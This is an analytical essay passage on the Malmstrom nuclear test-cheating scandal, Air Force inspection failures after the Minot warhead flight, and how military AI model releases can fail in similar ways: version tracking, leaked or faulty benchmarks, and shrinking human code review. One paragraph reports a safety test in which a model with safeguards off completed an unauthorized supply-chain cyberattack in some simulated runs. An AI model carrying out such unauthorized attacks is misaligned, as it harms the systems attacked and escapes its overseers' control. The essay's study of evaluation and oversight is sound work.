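Even without cheating, the tests would have had limits. Crews told Holmes's team that the questions rewarded finding small details in the manuals and had little to do with running a launch center. Wilson partly agreed, saying leaders had forgotten that performance in the field mattered more than performance in the classroom.

### Found on a phone

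A drug investigation exposed the cheating, which the testing system had not caught. In August 2013 the Air Force began investigating two officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California for drugs. Investigators found messages on the two officers' phones to or from 11 officers at six other bases, including two officers at Malmstrom, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. When investigators searched the phones of Malmstrom missileers, they found test material.

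Investigators first suspected 17 officers. When officials then approached all of Malmstrom's crews, 17 more admitted that they had at least known about the sharing, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. The Air Force took all 34 off crew duty and suspended their security clearances. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal* reports that by the end of January the Air Force had implicated 92, almost half of the base's launch officers. Wilson thought then that about 40 of them had cheated and that the rest had probably known and kept quiet.

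By the March briefing the total had reached 100. Holmes had reviewed 88 cases, found evidence of misconduct in 79 and cleared nine officers. The Air Force's criminal investigators had kept nine other cases, eight of them for mishandling classified information. That left 82 officers for their commanders to discipline, with penalties ranging from a letter of counseling to a court-martial.

Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives a breakdown of the 79:

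| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew but did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

In January, Wilson had expected most of the officers to be silent bystanders, but only five were, and 67 had received answers or other test information. The table doesn't show how many of the 67 used the information, and some of the 30 in the first row may never have asked for it. Wilson said that some of the 79 had taken part once and others many times.

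Officials initially dated the cheating to August and September 2013, but messages on the phones showed that it ran from November 2011 to November 2013. Four junior officers had passed on much of the material. Burns (2014), in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*, reports that investigators called them "librarians" because they were usually at the hub of the exchanges. Three of the four were also under investigation for drugs. One message contained a photograph of a classified answer.

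In two years, none of the officers who knew about the cheating reported it. "If one person had spoken up, this could have been very different," James said. Most of the 79 had received answers themselves, which gave them a reason to stay silent. Diffusion of responsibility may also have played a part.

### The commanders who lost their jobs

Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded all three missile bases, removed nine leaders at Malmstrom. They were the commander of the operations group and his deputy, the commanders of the three missile squadrons and the support squadron, two of the squadrons' operations directors, and the officer in charge of standards and evaluation. The wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. None of the ten had taken part in the cheating. The nine received at most a letter of reprimand and could stay in the Air Force, and no general was punished for the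 cheating.

Reporters asked Wilson what the nine had done wrong, and he said they should have known what their crews were doing. He had just blamed the missile force's leaders for micromanaging, so one reporter asked how commanders could be guilty of both. Wilson replied that a commander can know what is happening in a squadron without directing everyone's actions.

Holmes's findings help explain the combination. Leaders watched their crews closely where an inspector might find a fault, and lieutenants phoned a squadron commander for decisions they should have made themselves. But senior officers stayed out of the classroom during tests because they thought their presence was disruptive, and they preferred to watch crews in the simulator. The squadron commanders left the monthly tests to the support squadron.

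The support squadron gave the tests and the missile squadrons took them, but this separation of duties protected very little, though it was sensible in principle. All of these squadrons belonged to the same operations group, whose leaders wanted high averages, so nobody involved in the testing had a reason to ask whether the scores were too good. The separation probably made things worse by letting the squadron commanders treat honesty in the test room as somebody else's job.

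### Perfection, with help

In a 268-page report he finished in February 2014, Holmes traced the problem to leaders who demanded a standard that nobody could meet honestly and tolerated small kinds of help that made it look attainable.

He traced the demand to senior leaders who had called for a "zero defect" nuclear culture, which he described as "unrealistic and unobtainable". Pressure had increased when inspections became stricter after the Air Force's nuclear mistakes of 2007 and 2008. Commanders could lose their posts over a failed inspection and treated high test scores as a sign that a unit was ready for the next inspection. In October 2013 Malmstrom repeated an inspection it had failed two months earlier. The inspectors found no errors, and Stanley said his people were leaving with "a perfect score", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Missileers were still sharing test answers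 at about that time.

Instructors at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where missileers trained for about 100 days, led some students to expect help with tests once they reached their units. At the bases, crew commanders and test supervisors "took care of" junior officers. Crew commanders took the same test as their less experienced deputies, which added to the pressure to help them. Helping also felt natural, because the two officers worked as a team on alert and nobody expected either to run a launch center alone and from memory.

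Senior leaders further blurred the line between help and cheating by taking the tests as a group before the crews did. They wanted to check that the questions were reasonable, but the crews thought their bosses were helping each other. Global Strike Command and 20th Air Force had given no clear guidance on how much help was acceptable, and missileers could bring their phones into the testing area. Once crew commanders could hint at answers without getting in trouble, texting answers the night before may have seemed like a more efficient way to give the same help.

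Holmes found that none of the commanders knew the specific methods of cheating. But 60.2 percent of the missileers who answered his team's survey agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders were aware of improper behavior, and another 10.4 percent declined to answer the question. One said that leadership "pretends that cheating is not happening". The survey took place after the scandal broke, when many respondents had reason to spread the blame. The leaders' own statements are more telling, because some told investigators they were surprised by how the cheating was done but not that it had happened.

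The demand for perfection could also damage the two-person check, which depends on each officer being willing to speak up. Wilson said that fear of failure kept airmen from identifying and working on their weaknesses, and that they expected any error to attract attention from high up and perhaps end their careers. A launch officer who reported a partner's slip would then expose both of them to that attention. Wilson gave no example of a missileer keeping quiet for this reason, so the effect on the check is an inference.

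### Four officers or a whole culture

Stanley saw the scandal as a failure of character. In his resignation letter he blamed "extraordinarily selfish actions" by officers in charge of the most powerful weapon ever made, and regretted that not one airman had come forward. Wilson accepted most of Holmes's criticism of the culture but said the incident would probably never have happened without the four officers at its center. He added that 99.5 percent of Global Strike Command's people did excellent work every day, but most of those more than 25,000 people never took the tests. The 79 launch officers in Holmes's table were about four in ten of the roughly 190 at Malmstrom.

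The other two missile bases help test the two explanations. Their crews took similar tests under the same pressure, so if they didn't cheat, something particular to Malmstrom must have mattered. Investigators held focus groups at both bases and found no evidence of cheating. Wilson also had every missileer asked whether they knew of anything disqualifying, and nobody outside Malmstrom reported anything.

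The denials from officers at other bases are weak evidence of honesty. When reporters asked whether anyone had searched phones at those bases, Wilson said that investigators would have done so if a lead had pointed there. Officers at Malmstrom admitted knowing about the cheating only after investigators had found the messages. By the time officers elsewhere were asked, they had seen what happened to those who admitted it. In a single firsthand account, Edward Warren, who served at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming from 2009 to 2013, told NPR that he had seen a lot of cheating there, according to WRVO (2014).

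Holmes's survey supports the idea that Malmstrom was different. Malmstrom's missileers had less confidence in the fairness of the tests and in their commanders' ethics than those at the other bases, and the difference was statistically significant. But they were also the only ones surveyed during a scandal at their own base.

The culture explains more of what happened than the four officers do. They could send answers to a whole group at once by phone, which helps explain why the answers spread so far, but not why none of the 67 people who received the material reported it. About three quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and the retired Air Force officer Tony Carr argued that people so junior had probably adopted the standards they found when they arrived. Wilson came close to conceding the point when he said that if the four had served at another base, the scandal might have happened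 there instead, which could be true only if the other bases were just as open to it. Individual officers still made a choice, as the Pentagon's independent review insisted, and roughly half of Malmstrom's crews were never implicated.

### Sailors in Charleston, signatures in the Army

At about the same time, the Navy discovered exam cheating at a nuclear training unit in Charleston, South Carolina. Sailors there took an exam to qualify for an advanced watch station at a training reactor. The nuclear force required this qualification for promotion to chief petty officer, so sailors moved their families to Charleston to earn it and studied after 12-hour workdays. The Pentagon's review described the two scandals as remarkably alike. In both, a test of whether someone could do a job had come to decide careers, and people who doubted that the test measured anything useful felt less obliged to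 take it honestly.

Holmes's investigation for the Air Force covered leadership and culture as well as individual conduct. The Navy's inquiry established the facts about the accused sailors but did not examine whether larger problems had contributed. The review praised Holmes's approach and called for the Navy to report on the causes it had left out.

Elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear force, there was pressure to keep scores down. Sailors told the review team that if too many people passed, outside organizations would conclude that the exams weren't rigorous. Examiners therefore added obscure questions and asked sailors to recite procedures that nobody should perform from memory, so studying harder led to a harder test. Malmstrom's leaders took high scores as proof of readiness, while the Navy's outside examiners apparently took them as proof of lax testing. Neither view helps determine whether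 a particular sailor or missileer knows enough to stand watch. The review found that the Air Force's nuclear forces had also made some of their tests harder when results looked too good.

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College described a related habit in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). Army officers routinely reported that they had completed training and paperwork when they had not, because the service required more than they had time to do. By one earlier count, company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Officers who signed such reports often didn't think of it as lying. The headquarters that set an impossible requirement received the signatures it had asked for, and had little incentive to check whether the reports were true.

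The Army's false reports are closer to rubber stamps than the cheating at Malmstrom was, because Army officers certified work that nobody had done, while missileers with stolen answers still took the test. In both cases, though, the superior who relied on the result also wanted it to be good.

### What replaced the perfect score

Wilson announced in March 2014 that the Air Force would stop keeping scores and grade missileers only as pass or fail, with 90 percent still required to pass. He also planned to copy the way the Air Force evaluates aircrews. Over a 17-month cycle, each missileer would take an open-book test and a closed-book test, handle emergencies in a simulator, and work a real alert while an evaluator watched. Aircrews receive a file of the important questions in advance and take quarterly tests on it, and he thought missileers could do the same.

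Pass-or-fail grading removes most of the motive that Holmes identified. The officer in the earlier example, who knows 98 percent of the answers, passes almost every time and gains almost nothing by cheating. An officer who knows only 85 percent would pass a 30-question test about a third of the time without cheating, and so still has a strong reason to cheat. Officers like this are the most important to identify. Publishing the questions helps here, because an officer who learns every answer in the file has done what the Air Force wants.

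Michigan Public (2014) described two officers practicing a launch in a simulator, a full mock-up of a launch center. Performance there would count more toward future promotions. Cheating by text message is harder in the simulator, and the exercise is much closer to the real job. But evaluating two people together can hide a weak one, because a strong commander can help a deputy through the procedure, as crew commanders had done with the written tests. To learn whether each officer would catch the other's mistake, an evaluator has to see one of them make a mistake.

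Linking simulator results to promotion could also recreate the old problem. Commanders still have to rank officers whose work produces little to measure, and they could come to rely on simulator results as they did on test scores. Wilson acknowledged that the monthly simulator sessions had already turned from training into evaluations. Holmes regarded this loss of separation as one of the conditions behind the cheating, because people who expect a grade tend to hide what they don't know. The Pentagon's review suggested letting qualified crews record some of their own training during real alerts, as aircrews do, and having evaluators work mostly in the launch centers.

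Wilson told Malmstrom's missileers in February 2014, "It is okay to fail," according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. Whether they believed him would depend on what happened to the next officer who failed.

Neither he nor James explained at the March briefing how the Air Force would judge whether the new system worked. An absence of further scandals would prove little, because the old system had gone two years without one before a drug case exposed the cheating. A better measure would be to compare each officer's written results with what evaluators see on alert and look for people who do well only on the written tests.

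## Why inspections missed the decline

The harsh inspections that commanders at Malmstrom feared were a response to the Minot flight, because earlier inspections had given no warning of it. Inspectors can find out whether the people who move warheads and sit on alert are following the rules. Before 2007, they saw too little of the daily work to notice the steps crews were skipping. After 2008, they came so often that preparing for them took time away from that work.

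A Nuclear Surety Inspection grades how well a unit keeps its weapons safe, secure and under control, and the Air Force had to hold one at least every 18 months. A Nuclear Operational Readiness Inspection grades whether the unit could carry out its wartime mission. The Air Force stopped readiness inspections in the early 1990s and resumed them in March 1996. Its rules then allowed up to five years between them, so, as Schlesinger's task force pointed out, an airman could serve a whole tour at a nuclear base without seeing one.

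### Minot's record and Barksdale's

Raaberg reviewed 12 major inspections of Minot's bomb wing since 1996 and found that the wing had passed ten. It did well in all four readiness inspections and passed six surety inspections. It failed one in 2003 over an error in loading missiles. In 2004 inspectors marked it unsatisfactory for its support of the missile wing on the same base, because it had repeatedly supplied an unserviceable tractor for moving nuclear cargo. Raaberg considered both failures isolated and unrelated to the August flight. He called the inspectors "firm, fair and consistent", but left it to other audits to confirm that.

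Barksdale's record was worse. Its wing received a marginal grade in 1999 and failed an inspection in 2000 over how it handled equipment. It failed again in 2005 for faults in loading weapons and controlling entry to shelters. Inspectors also found that the wing had let people without a reliability certificate handle nuclear code documents.

Minot's handlers let the warheads out and Barksdale's munitions crew found them, although the two bases' records in early August 2007 suggested that trouble was more likely at Barksdale. Barksdale's failure in 2005 may even have helped, if it made its crews relearn how to open a shelter, but Raaberg doesn't discuss this. The records still had some value, since the navigator who looked at one missile out of twelve came from Barksdale's wing.

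### The failed test of 25 June

The only warning about Minot's payload checks came nine weeks before the flight, when a two-person handling crew failed a surprise evaluation. Raaberg found the failure in the records of the wing's own quality-assurance program. He found no trend in reports from advisers who had visited the wing in the same month as the evaluation to help it prepare for inspection, although he thought such visits tended to be tougher than graded inspections.

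Raaberg doesn't say how many crews the evaluators had tested, so it is unclear how much one failure should have worried the squadron. A single failure would suggest a widespread problem if they had tested three crews, but only a weak crew if they had tested a hundred.

People who know a procedure but usually skip it tend to do it properly in front of an evaluator. This crew failed while an evaluator was watching, so its members had probably never learned the procedure, or had used the short version for so long that they had forgotten the full one. The squadron had other reasons for concern. One sergeant on the August team had received two letters of reprimand, one of them for not following a checklist. He was probably the sergeant who had failed in June, because the published report, which hides the names, cites the same document for one of his violations and for the failed test.

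### What the inspectors got to see

The Defense Science Board concluded that inspectors at every level had missed the shortcuts at the bomber bases. It found that a readiness inspection sometimes required a wing to prepare as few as one aircraft, while Barksdale was supposed to practice with at least 40. If the crews of 4 of those 40 bombers would make a serious mistake, an inspector who picks one bomber at random has a 10 percent chance of choosing one of the four. Picking ten bombers raises the chance of including at least one to 70 percent. If the wing chooses the one bomber to be inspected, the chance could be close to zero.

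Major General Polly Peyer led an Air Force review of the whole nuclear force after the Minot flight. According to the record of the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, she found that the Air Force scheduled surety inspections as much as 18 months ahead. Commanders could often negotiate the date, and they picked their best people and equipment, which the review called "cherry-picking". Raaberg found no evidence of this in the inspections he examined, but an inspection report would not normally list the people a commander had held back from the inspection. Peyer asked squadron, group and wing leaders whether inspection results reflected what their units could do, and they split almost evenly.

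Units got 72 hours' warning of even a "no-notice" inspection, while Strategic Air Command had given less than an hour's during the Cold War. Three days is plenty of time to remind handlers to bring a flashlight. Some people in the Air Force told Schlesinger's task force that a unit could do little to prepare in 72 hours, and they may have been right about getting a fleet of bombers ready for war.

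Inspectors had also probably never graded a flight like the one in August. Peyer told the senators in writing that inspectors assessed peacetime transport only during surety inspections, and gave the example of a warhead travelling in a C-17 cargo plane. A bomber carrying missiles everyone believed were harmless fits neither kind of inspection well. But crews had to check the payloads whenever they opened a shelter, so inspectors had chances to watch that step.

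Inspectors knew less than they used to. Their average experience of nuclear work fell from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 years in 2007. A typical team might borrow up to half its members from other organizations. Headquarters wrote instructions without consulting inspectors, who often had to guess what it meant. An inspector who had learned nuclear work at a bomber base after the Cold War might have learned the short version of a check, and would then have seen nothing wrong when a crew used it.

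Schlesinger's task force published the pass rates for surety inspections across the Air Force. The last six years were erratic:

| Fiscal year | Inspections | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2004 | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| 2005 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| 2006 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2007 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2008, to July | 16 | 13 | 81% |

In the 21 years from 1988, units passed 364 of 440 inspections, or 83 percent. The only years without a failure were 2006 and 2007, and fiscal 2007 ended a month after the warheads flew to Louisiana. "Something is clearly wrong," the task force wrote. At the long-run rate, 18 passes in a row would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. That suggests the perfect years were not just luck, but the evidence is weaker because those two years were picked out afterwards as the most striking.

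Senator John Warner asked whether all this amounted to an indictment of the inspection system. Raaberg said it did not, because a surety inspection checks whether a particular unit complies with the rules and was not designed to assess the culture of the Air Force. Welch was more critical, testifying that the scope of inspections had become "too limited" and that readiness inspections no longer demonstrated readiness. In a written answer, he added that the inspectors had done what their leaders asked, but that nobody had insisted on tests demanding enough to expose the problems.

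Raaberg is right that a compliance inspection can't measure a decline in morale or expertise. But that defense doesn't cover the failure at Minot, because surety inspections exist to enforce rules like reading a payload label before moving a missile.

### What a pass can prove

An announced, graded inspection measures the best a unit can do, because the unit has months to prepare and can put forward its best people. Failures like Barksdale's are therefore strong evidence of a problem, while passes like Minot's show only that some of the unit's people know the procedure.

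A no-notice sample measures what crews usually do, provided the inspectors choose the crews and the days at random. If 30 percent of crews normally skip the payload check but every crew does it when expecting an inspector, an announced inspection will find no skipped checks, however many crews it covers. An inspector who observed ten randomly chosen crews without notice would have a 97 percent chance of catching at least one skipping the check.

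Inspectors who observe ten crews can find that a problem exists but not how common it is. If three of the ten skip the check, the true share of crews that skip it could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Estimating that share to within about 10 percentage points would take roughly 80 observations.

A surprise visit prevents a unit from rehearsing, but once an evaluator walks into the shelter, the crew knows that someone is watching. People may then behave better than usual, and more observations can't fix that.

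Records made before anyone started investigating avoid this problem. Minot's security log showed when each shelter opened and closed, and a complete check took about 45 minutes, so anyone could have used the log to find teams that finished too quickly. These times can show that a crew didn't have time to read the labels, but not that a crew with enough time read them.

Even visits meant for coaching could turn into preparation for a grade. The Air Force had ungraded staff assistance visits, in which headquarters experts were supposed to coach a unit. One squadron commander told Schlesinger's task force that the leader of such a visit had asked him whether his unit was ready for its next inspection, instead of giving him a frank opinion of the unit. In a separate report on inspections, the Defense Science Board (2008) said inspectors should only assess a wing, not teach or mentor it, according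 to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a separate part of the Pentagon, already sent teams to Air Force bases every five years, but the Air Force decided whether a base had passed. The Board also proposed that the agency inspect the Air Force's inspectors instead of the bases, and report its findings both to the Air Force and outside it.

### A new command and harder inspections

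In the months after the Minot flight, the Air Force ran a limited surety inspection of every nuclear-capable unit. Schlesinger's task force wanted readiness inspections at least every three years, some inspections without warning, and one standard for the whole service, since each major command had been running its own inspections.

The task force also wanted to put one command in charge of all the bombers and land-based missiles, because no senior leader "owned" the nuclear mission. The Defense Science Board had rejected a smaller version, which would have grouped all the nuclear forces in a single subdivision of a command, because it feared that a big reorganization would delay more urgent repairs. The Air Force sided with the task force. It announced the new Global Strike Command in October 2008 and set up a provisional headquarters on 12 January 2009, according to Arms Control Today.

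More failures followed at first. Malmstrom received an unsatisfactory rating in October 2008, and F.E. Warren Air Force Base received one in December. Inspectors who look harder will fail more units even if nothing else changes, so these ratings don't show that the missile bases had got worse.

Congress wanted to know whether the Air Force was carrying out the reforms. In February 2008, Air Force witnesses told the Senate Armed Services Committee that nearly a quarter of the recommendations were complete, but one of them later said in the same hearing that 41 of 124 were, which is a third. Two senators then requested the review that became the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009). Counting completed recommendations is useful, but it doesn't show whether handlers now read the labels.

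By 2011 the Air Force was inspecting its nuclear units so often that they lacked the time and resources to fix the faults inspectors found, according to *Defense Science Board*, Kristensen's online article about the Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011). At the small American units that look after nuclear bombs on allied bases in Europe, 80 to 90 inspectors might arrive to examine fewer than 150 people. The assessment was favorable overall, and Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted its view that the measures since 2008 had corrected many deficiencies, but the Board warned that satisfying inspectors could compete with being ready for the mission.

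It advised a gradual return to the 18-month schedule, with extra inspections only after an unsatisfactory rating or a significant negative trend. That would give units time to fix the problems inspectors had already found, but it relies on ordinary inspections to detect trouble. Minot would not have qualified for an extra inspection under this rule in the summer of 2007. It had last failed an inspection three years earlier, and Raaberg, who knew what to look for, could find only a slight trend.

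The Board also recommended restricting and monitoring people less. The Air Force's Personnel Reliability Program, which certifies that people are fit to work with nuclear weapons, had gone beyond what the Defense Department required. If an Air Force doctor referred an airman to an off-base clinic for any reason, the program automatically suspended the airman until he or she reported back to the base's medical staff. The Board thought the constant threat of suspension had created distrust, and wanted the Air Force to apply the department's standard instead. The rule could also discourage airmen from seeing a doctor, which would make the program worse at identifying people who are unfit for nuclear work.

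### Did the pressure cause the cheating?

Lowther argues most directly that harsh inspections contributed to the cheating at Malmstrom. Michael Morgan, a senior official at Global Strike Command who had led a missile wing, told him that the events of 2007 and 2008 had brought "exceptionally difficult inspections with the results being published openly". Many current and former officers told Lowther that tighter inspections and closer oversight, imposed on a force short of people and money, had helped motivate the cheating.

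Lowther relies on what officers told him, and he doesn't say how many he asked or how he chose them. Some of them had reason to prefer an explanation that blamed the system. His account also isn't fully independent of Holmes's finding that fear of inspections had raised the pressure for high scores, because Lowther had served on Holmes's team.

The timing fits the idea that stricter inspections may have contributed to the cheating, since the earliest messages investigators found date from November 2011, about three years after inspections became stricter. But investigators were searching phones, and older cheating might not have left messages. A launch officer who served from 1973 to 1977 commented under Lowther's article that crews in his day called the system "Management By Fear", so the pressure may be much older than the reforms. The other two missile bases faced the same inspections,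 and investigators found no evidence of cheating there, although they did not look as hard.

Inspections probably did add to the pressure, but nobody has measured how much they mattered compared with the promotion system.

The harder inspections did not expose the cheating either, although Malmstrom had two of them between August and October 2013. An outside panel also missed it. The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review*, published in April 2013, called the nuclear force professional and disciplined. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the panel had seen better morale and important improvements in the inspection system. The panel had gathered its information between April and December 2012, in the middle of the two years of cheating. But a RAND Corporation study of missileers highlighted problems with their morale in 2013, according to Lowther.

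The Board may have described most of the force correctly, and it hadn't set out to audit the tests. But its members were outsiders and the force knew they were coming, so their visits had some of the limits of an announced inspection.

After the scandal, the missile wings replaced the monthly written tests with an extra monthly session in the simulator, where a crew no longer lost its qualification for making a mistake. This restored some of the ungraded practice whose loss Holmes had criticized.

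It is hard to tell from later dismissals whether inspections have improved. In 2023 the Air Force removed two commanders and four of their subordinates at Minot, saying this was necessary to maintain very high standards. In 2024 it removed the colonel in charge of missile maintenance at Malmstrom after a commander-directed investigation, according to *Air Force Commander of Nuclear Missile Maintenance at Malmstrom Fired After Investigation*. It did not disclose what the investigation was about, so it is unclear whether an inspector had found a problem or someone in the unit had reported one.

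## Where a military model release can fail in the same ways

Unlike inspectors at a nuclear base, who can compare what a crew does with a written procedure, officials who approve AI models for military use often have no such procedure, because the Pentagon's main public rule on testing AI does not cover the models the department wants to field fastest.

That rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), sets out how testers should judge AI systems in realistic military conditions. It focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that people have labeled, such as aerial photographs marked with the vehicles they show. It excludes generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department intends to extend the manual to these once it has mature methods for testing them.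 Under its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, aims to make companies' newest models, most of which are generative, available to troops within 30 days of public release.

A release takes roughly five steps. Someone identifies the exact weights, runs an evaluation, writes a report, and describes what has changed and what the model is for. Then an official signs. Each step has a counterpart in the failures at Minot or Malmstrom. These analogies show where a release could go wrong, but they are not evidence that a military release has.

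### Which version did they test?

Model weights are a computer file, and nobody can tell two versions apart at a glance. Live and dummy cruise missiles pose the same problem. Developers may train a model further or compress it to run on a drone's small computer, and the result can keep the old name while behaving differently. If testers evaluate one version and a unit installs the next, the test report can be accurate but describe the wrong model. Similarly, Minot's schedule slides still listed a pylon after supervisors had replaced it.

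Engineers can guard against this with little effort by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing any number in the file changes the string. The manual requires test plans to track changes through "data and model versioning", and testers must consider whether compressing or converting a model has altered its performance. But it doesn't require a hash, or require anyone to compare the file that testers evaluated with the one a unit installs. Approving the training recipe instead of the file would not help because, according to the manual, training twice on the same data can produce different models. A hash also helps only if someone checks it, as with a missile's serial number.

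Commercial models make the problem harder, because a company may run the model on its own computers and update it without telling its customers. The clearest public rule on this is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026). It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't define "materially", so a company could plausibly treat a few weeks of further training as routine maintenance.

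A model also runs alongside other software, which testers may not have included. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's standard safeguards switched off before the model's public release. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model completed an unauthorized attack through the software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Switching the safeguards off is a sensible way to study the model, and the institute disclosed it. But an official who took 29.2 percent as the rate for the public product would be applying the result to a different system, one with the safeguards on.

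### Who has seen the questions?

The manual's most careful guidance covers the evaluation itself, which uses four separate sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune it with the second. They share the third with the testers so that both sides measure the model the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It contains no examples from the other three and should include conditions that are new to the model. Testers should also enlarge it over time.

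This arrangement combines separation of duties with an independent check. It protects against developers passing tests they wrote themselves, which can happen without any dishonesty. A team that trained its vehicle model on clear summer photographs may well test it on similar photographs, and a score of 98 percent would then be a poor guide to the model's performance in winter.

The weak point is the program manager, who has to deliver the system. The manager helps set up the "trusted agent" who maintains the test data, and also writes the criteria that trigger more testing once the model is in service. A manager with a tight budget has a reason to make those criteria hard to meet. The Pentagon's operational test office reviews the testing documents for programs on its oversight list, which should limit the risk.

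The manual's safeguards don't cover a chatbot, so a military buyer in a hurry may turn to public benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models. These tests can become unreliable. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped recommending a test that it had published in August 2024 and that the industry had adopted. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the test as a set of 500 programming problems and rates it "Flawed".

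Scores had risen slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the unsolved problems were too hard or faulty. It audited the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about one in six of the full set. The problems and their solutions had also leaked into the data that companies use to train models, which OpenAI compared to giving out the questions and answers before an exam.

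The result resembles Malmstrom, where officers' shared answers made their scores meaningless. Here nobody had to cheat, because the problems come from public software projects and developers train their models on public code. Leaked answers make a model look better than it is and faulty tests make it look worse, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were also broken. Such flaws can affect decisions about safety as well as sales. OpenAI acknowledged that a faulty evaluation can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release.

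### What the signer reads

After the tests, someone has to summarize the many results in a document an official can read. The manual requires the testing strategy to include a model card, which briefly describes what the model can do, where it fails and how well it scored. It also calls for testers to help write contracts that give them enough access to the developer's training data and trained model to evaluate the developer's results. So testers should be able to rerun the developer's tests, but the manual doesn't require them to.

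Senior reviewers have less direct contact with the model. For some programs, the Pentagon's research and engineering office does an "independent analysis" of the test data and reports, then advises the official who makes the decision. That analysis can catch a conclusion the data don't support, but it will rarely catch bad data. A reviewer who reads only the model card is in much the same position as Minot's section representatives with their slides, because both rely on a convenient, usually correct summary by a trusted colleague.

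The description of changes and intended use matters because an approval can stay in force after the model or its use changes. Suppose an official approves the vehicle model for daytime surveillance in the desert. Developers later retrain it with night images, and a targeting unit asks to use it. The original tests provide little evidence about how the new weights will perform or whether the model is suitable for targeting. On paper, the manual addresses this problem reasonably well. Test plans must record when developers retrain a model and how its performance has changed since earlier tests, and each program needs a plan for spotting changes that call for new testing.

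However, it doesn't name an official who must approve each new set of weights, or list what that person must examine before signing. Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum sets these requirements for generative models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers nonbinding advice on testing during development.

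More rules are coming. Section 1533 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team will close by 2030, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*. The June memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods for national-security AI. The government will publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see what a release authority has to check.

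### More to review and fewer reviewers

The best direct evidence on what happens to review when AI speeds up the work comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. Developers submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 percent of these changes.

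| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give. If the table's percentages and volumes start from the same period, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

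By the earlier formula for a pair, if each checker misses 10 percent of faults and the second is absent for 11 percent of the changes, the pair misses 2.0 percent of faults. If the second is absent for 32 percent, the pair misses 3.9 percent, even if everyone who does review is careful. These figures leave out the faults that automated tools catch, which could be many.

He and colleagues looked for a drop in quality and found none. The share of changes that undid earlier work declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated tools caught what people used to catch, or perhaps human review had been catching fewer faults than the company assumed. These measures may also be too coarse, since they miss defects that surface slowly. An approval without a comment isn't always a rubber stamp, because a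 careful reader may find nothing to object to. AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20 percent longer from first review to acceptance. The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use.

An automated reviewer can add something to a human review, but adding more of them may not help much. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two humans and 5.1 percent for a human and an AI. So one automated reviewer working alongside a person gives something close to a separate opinion, while a panel of them is more like several people who trained together. Overlap alone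 doesn't prove shared blind spots, since two excellent reviewers would also agree about real faults. But the AI panel agreed with the human panel on only about half of its specific criticisms.

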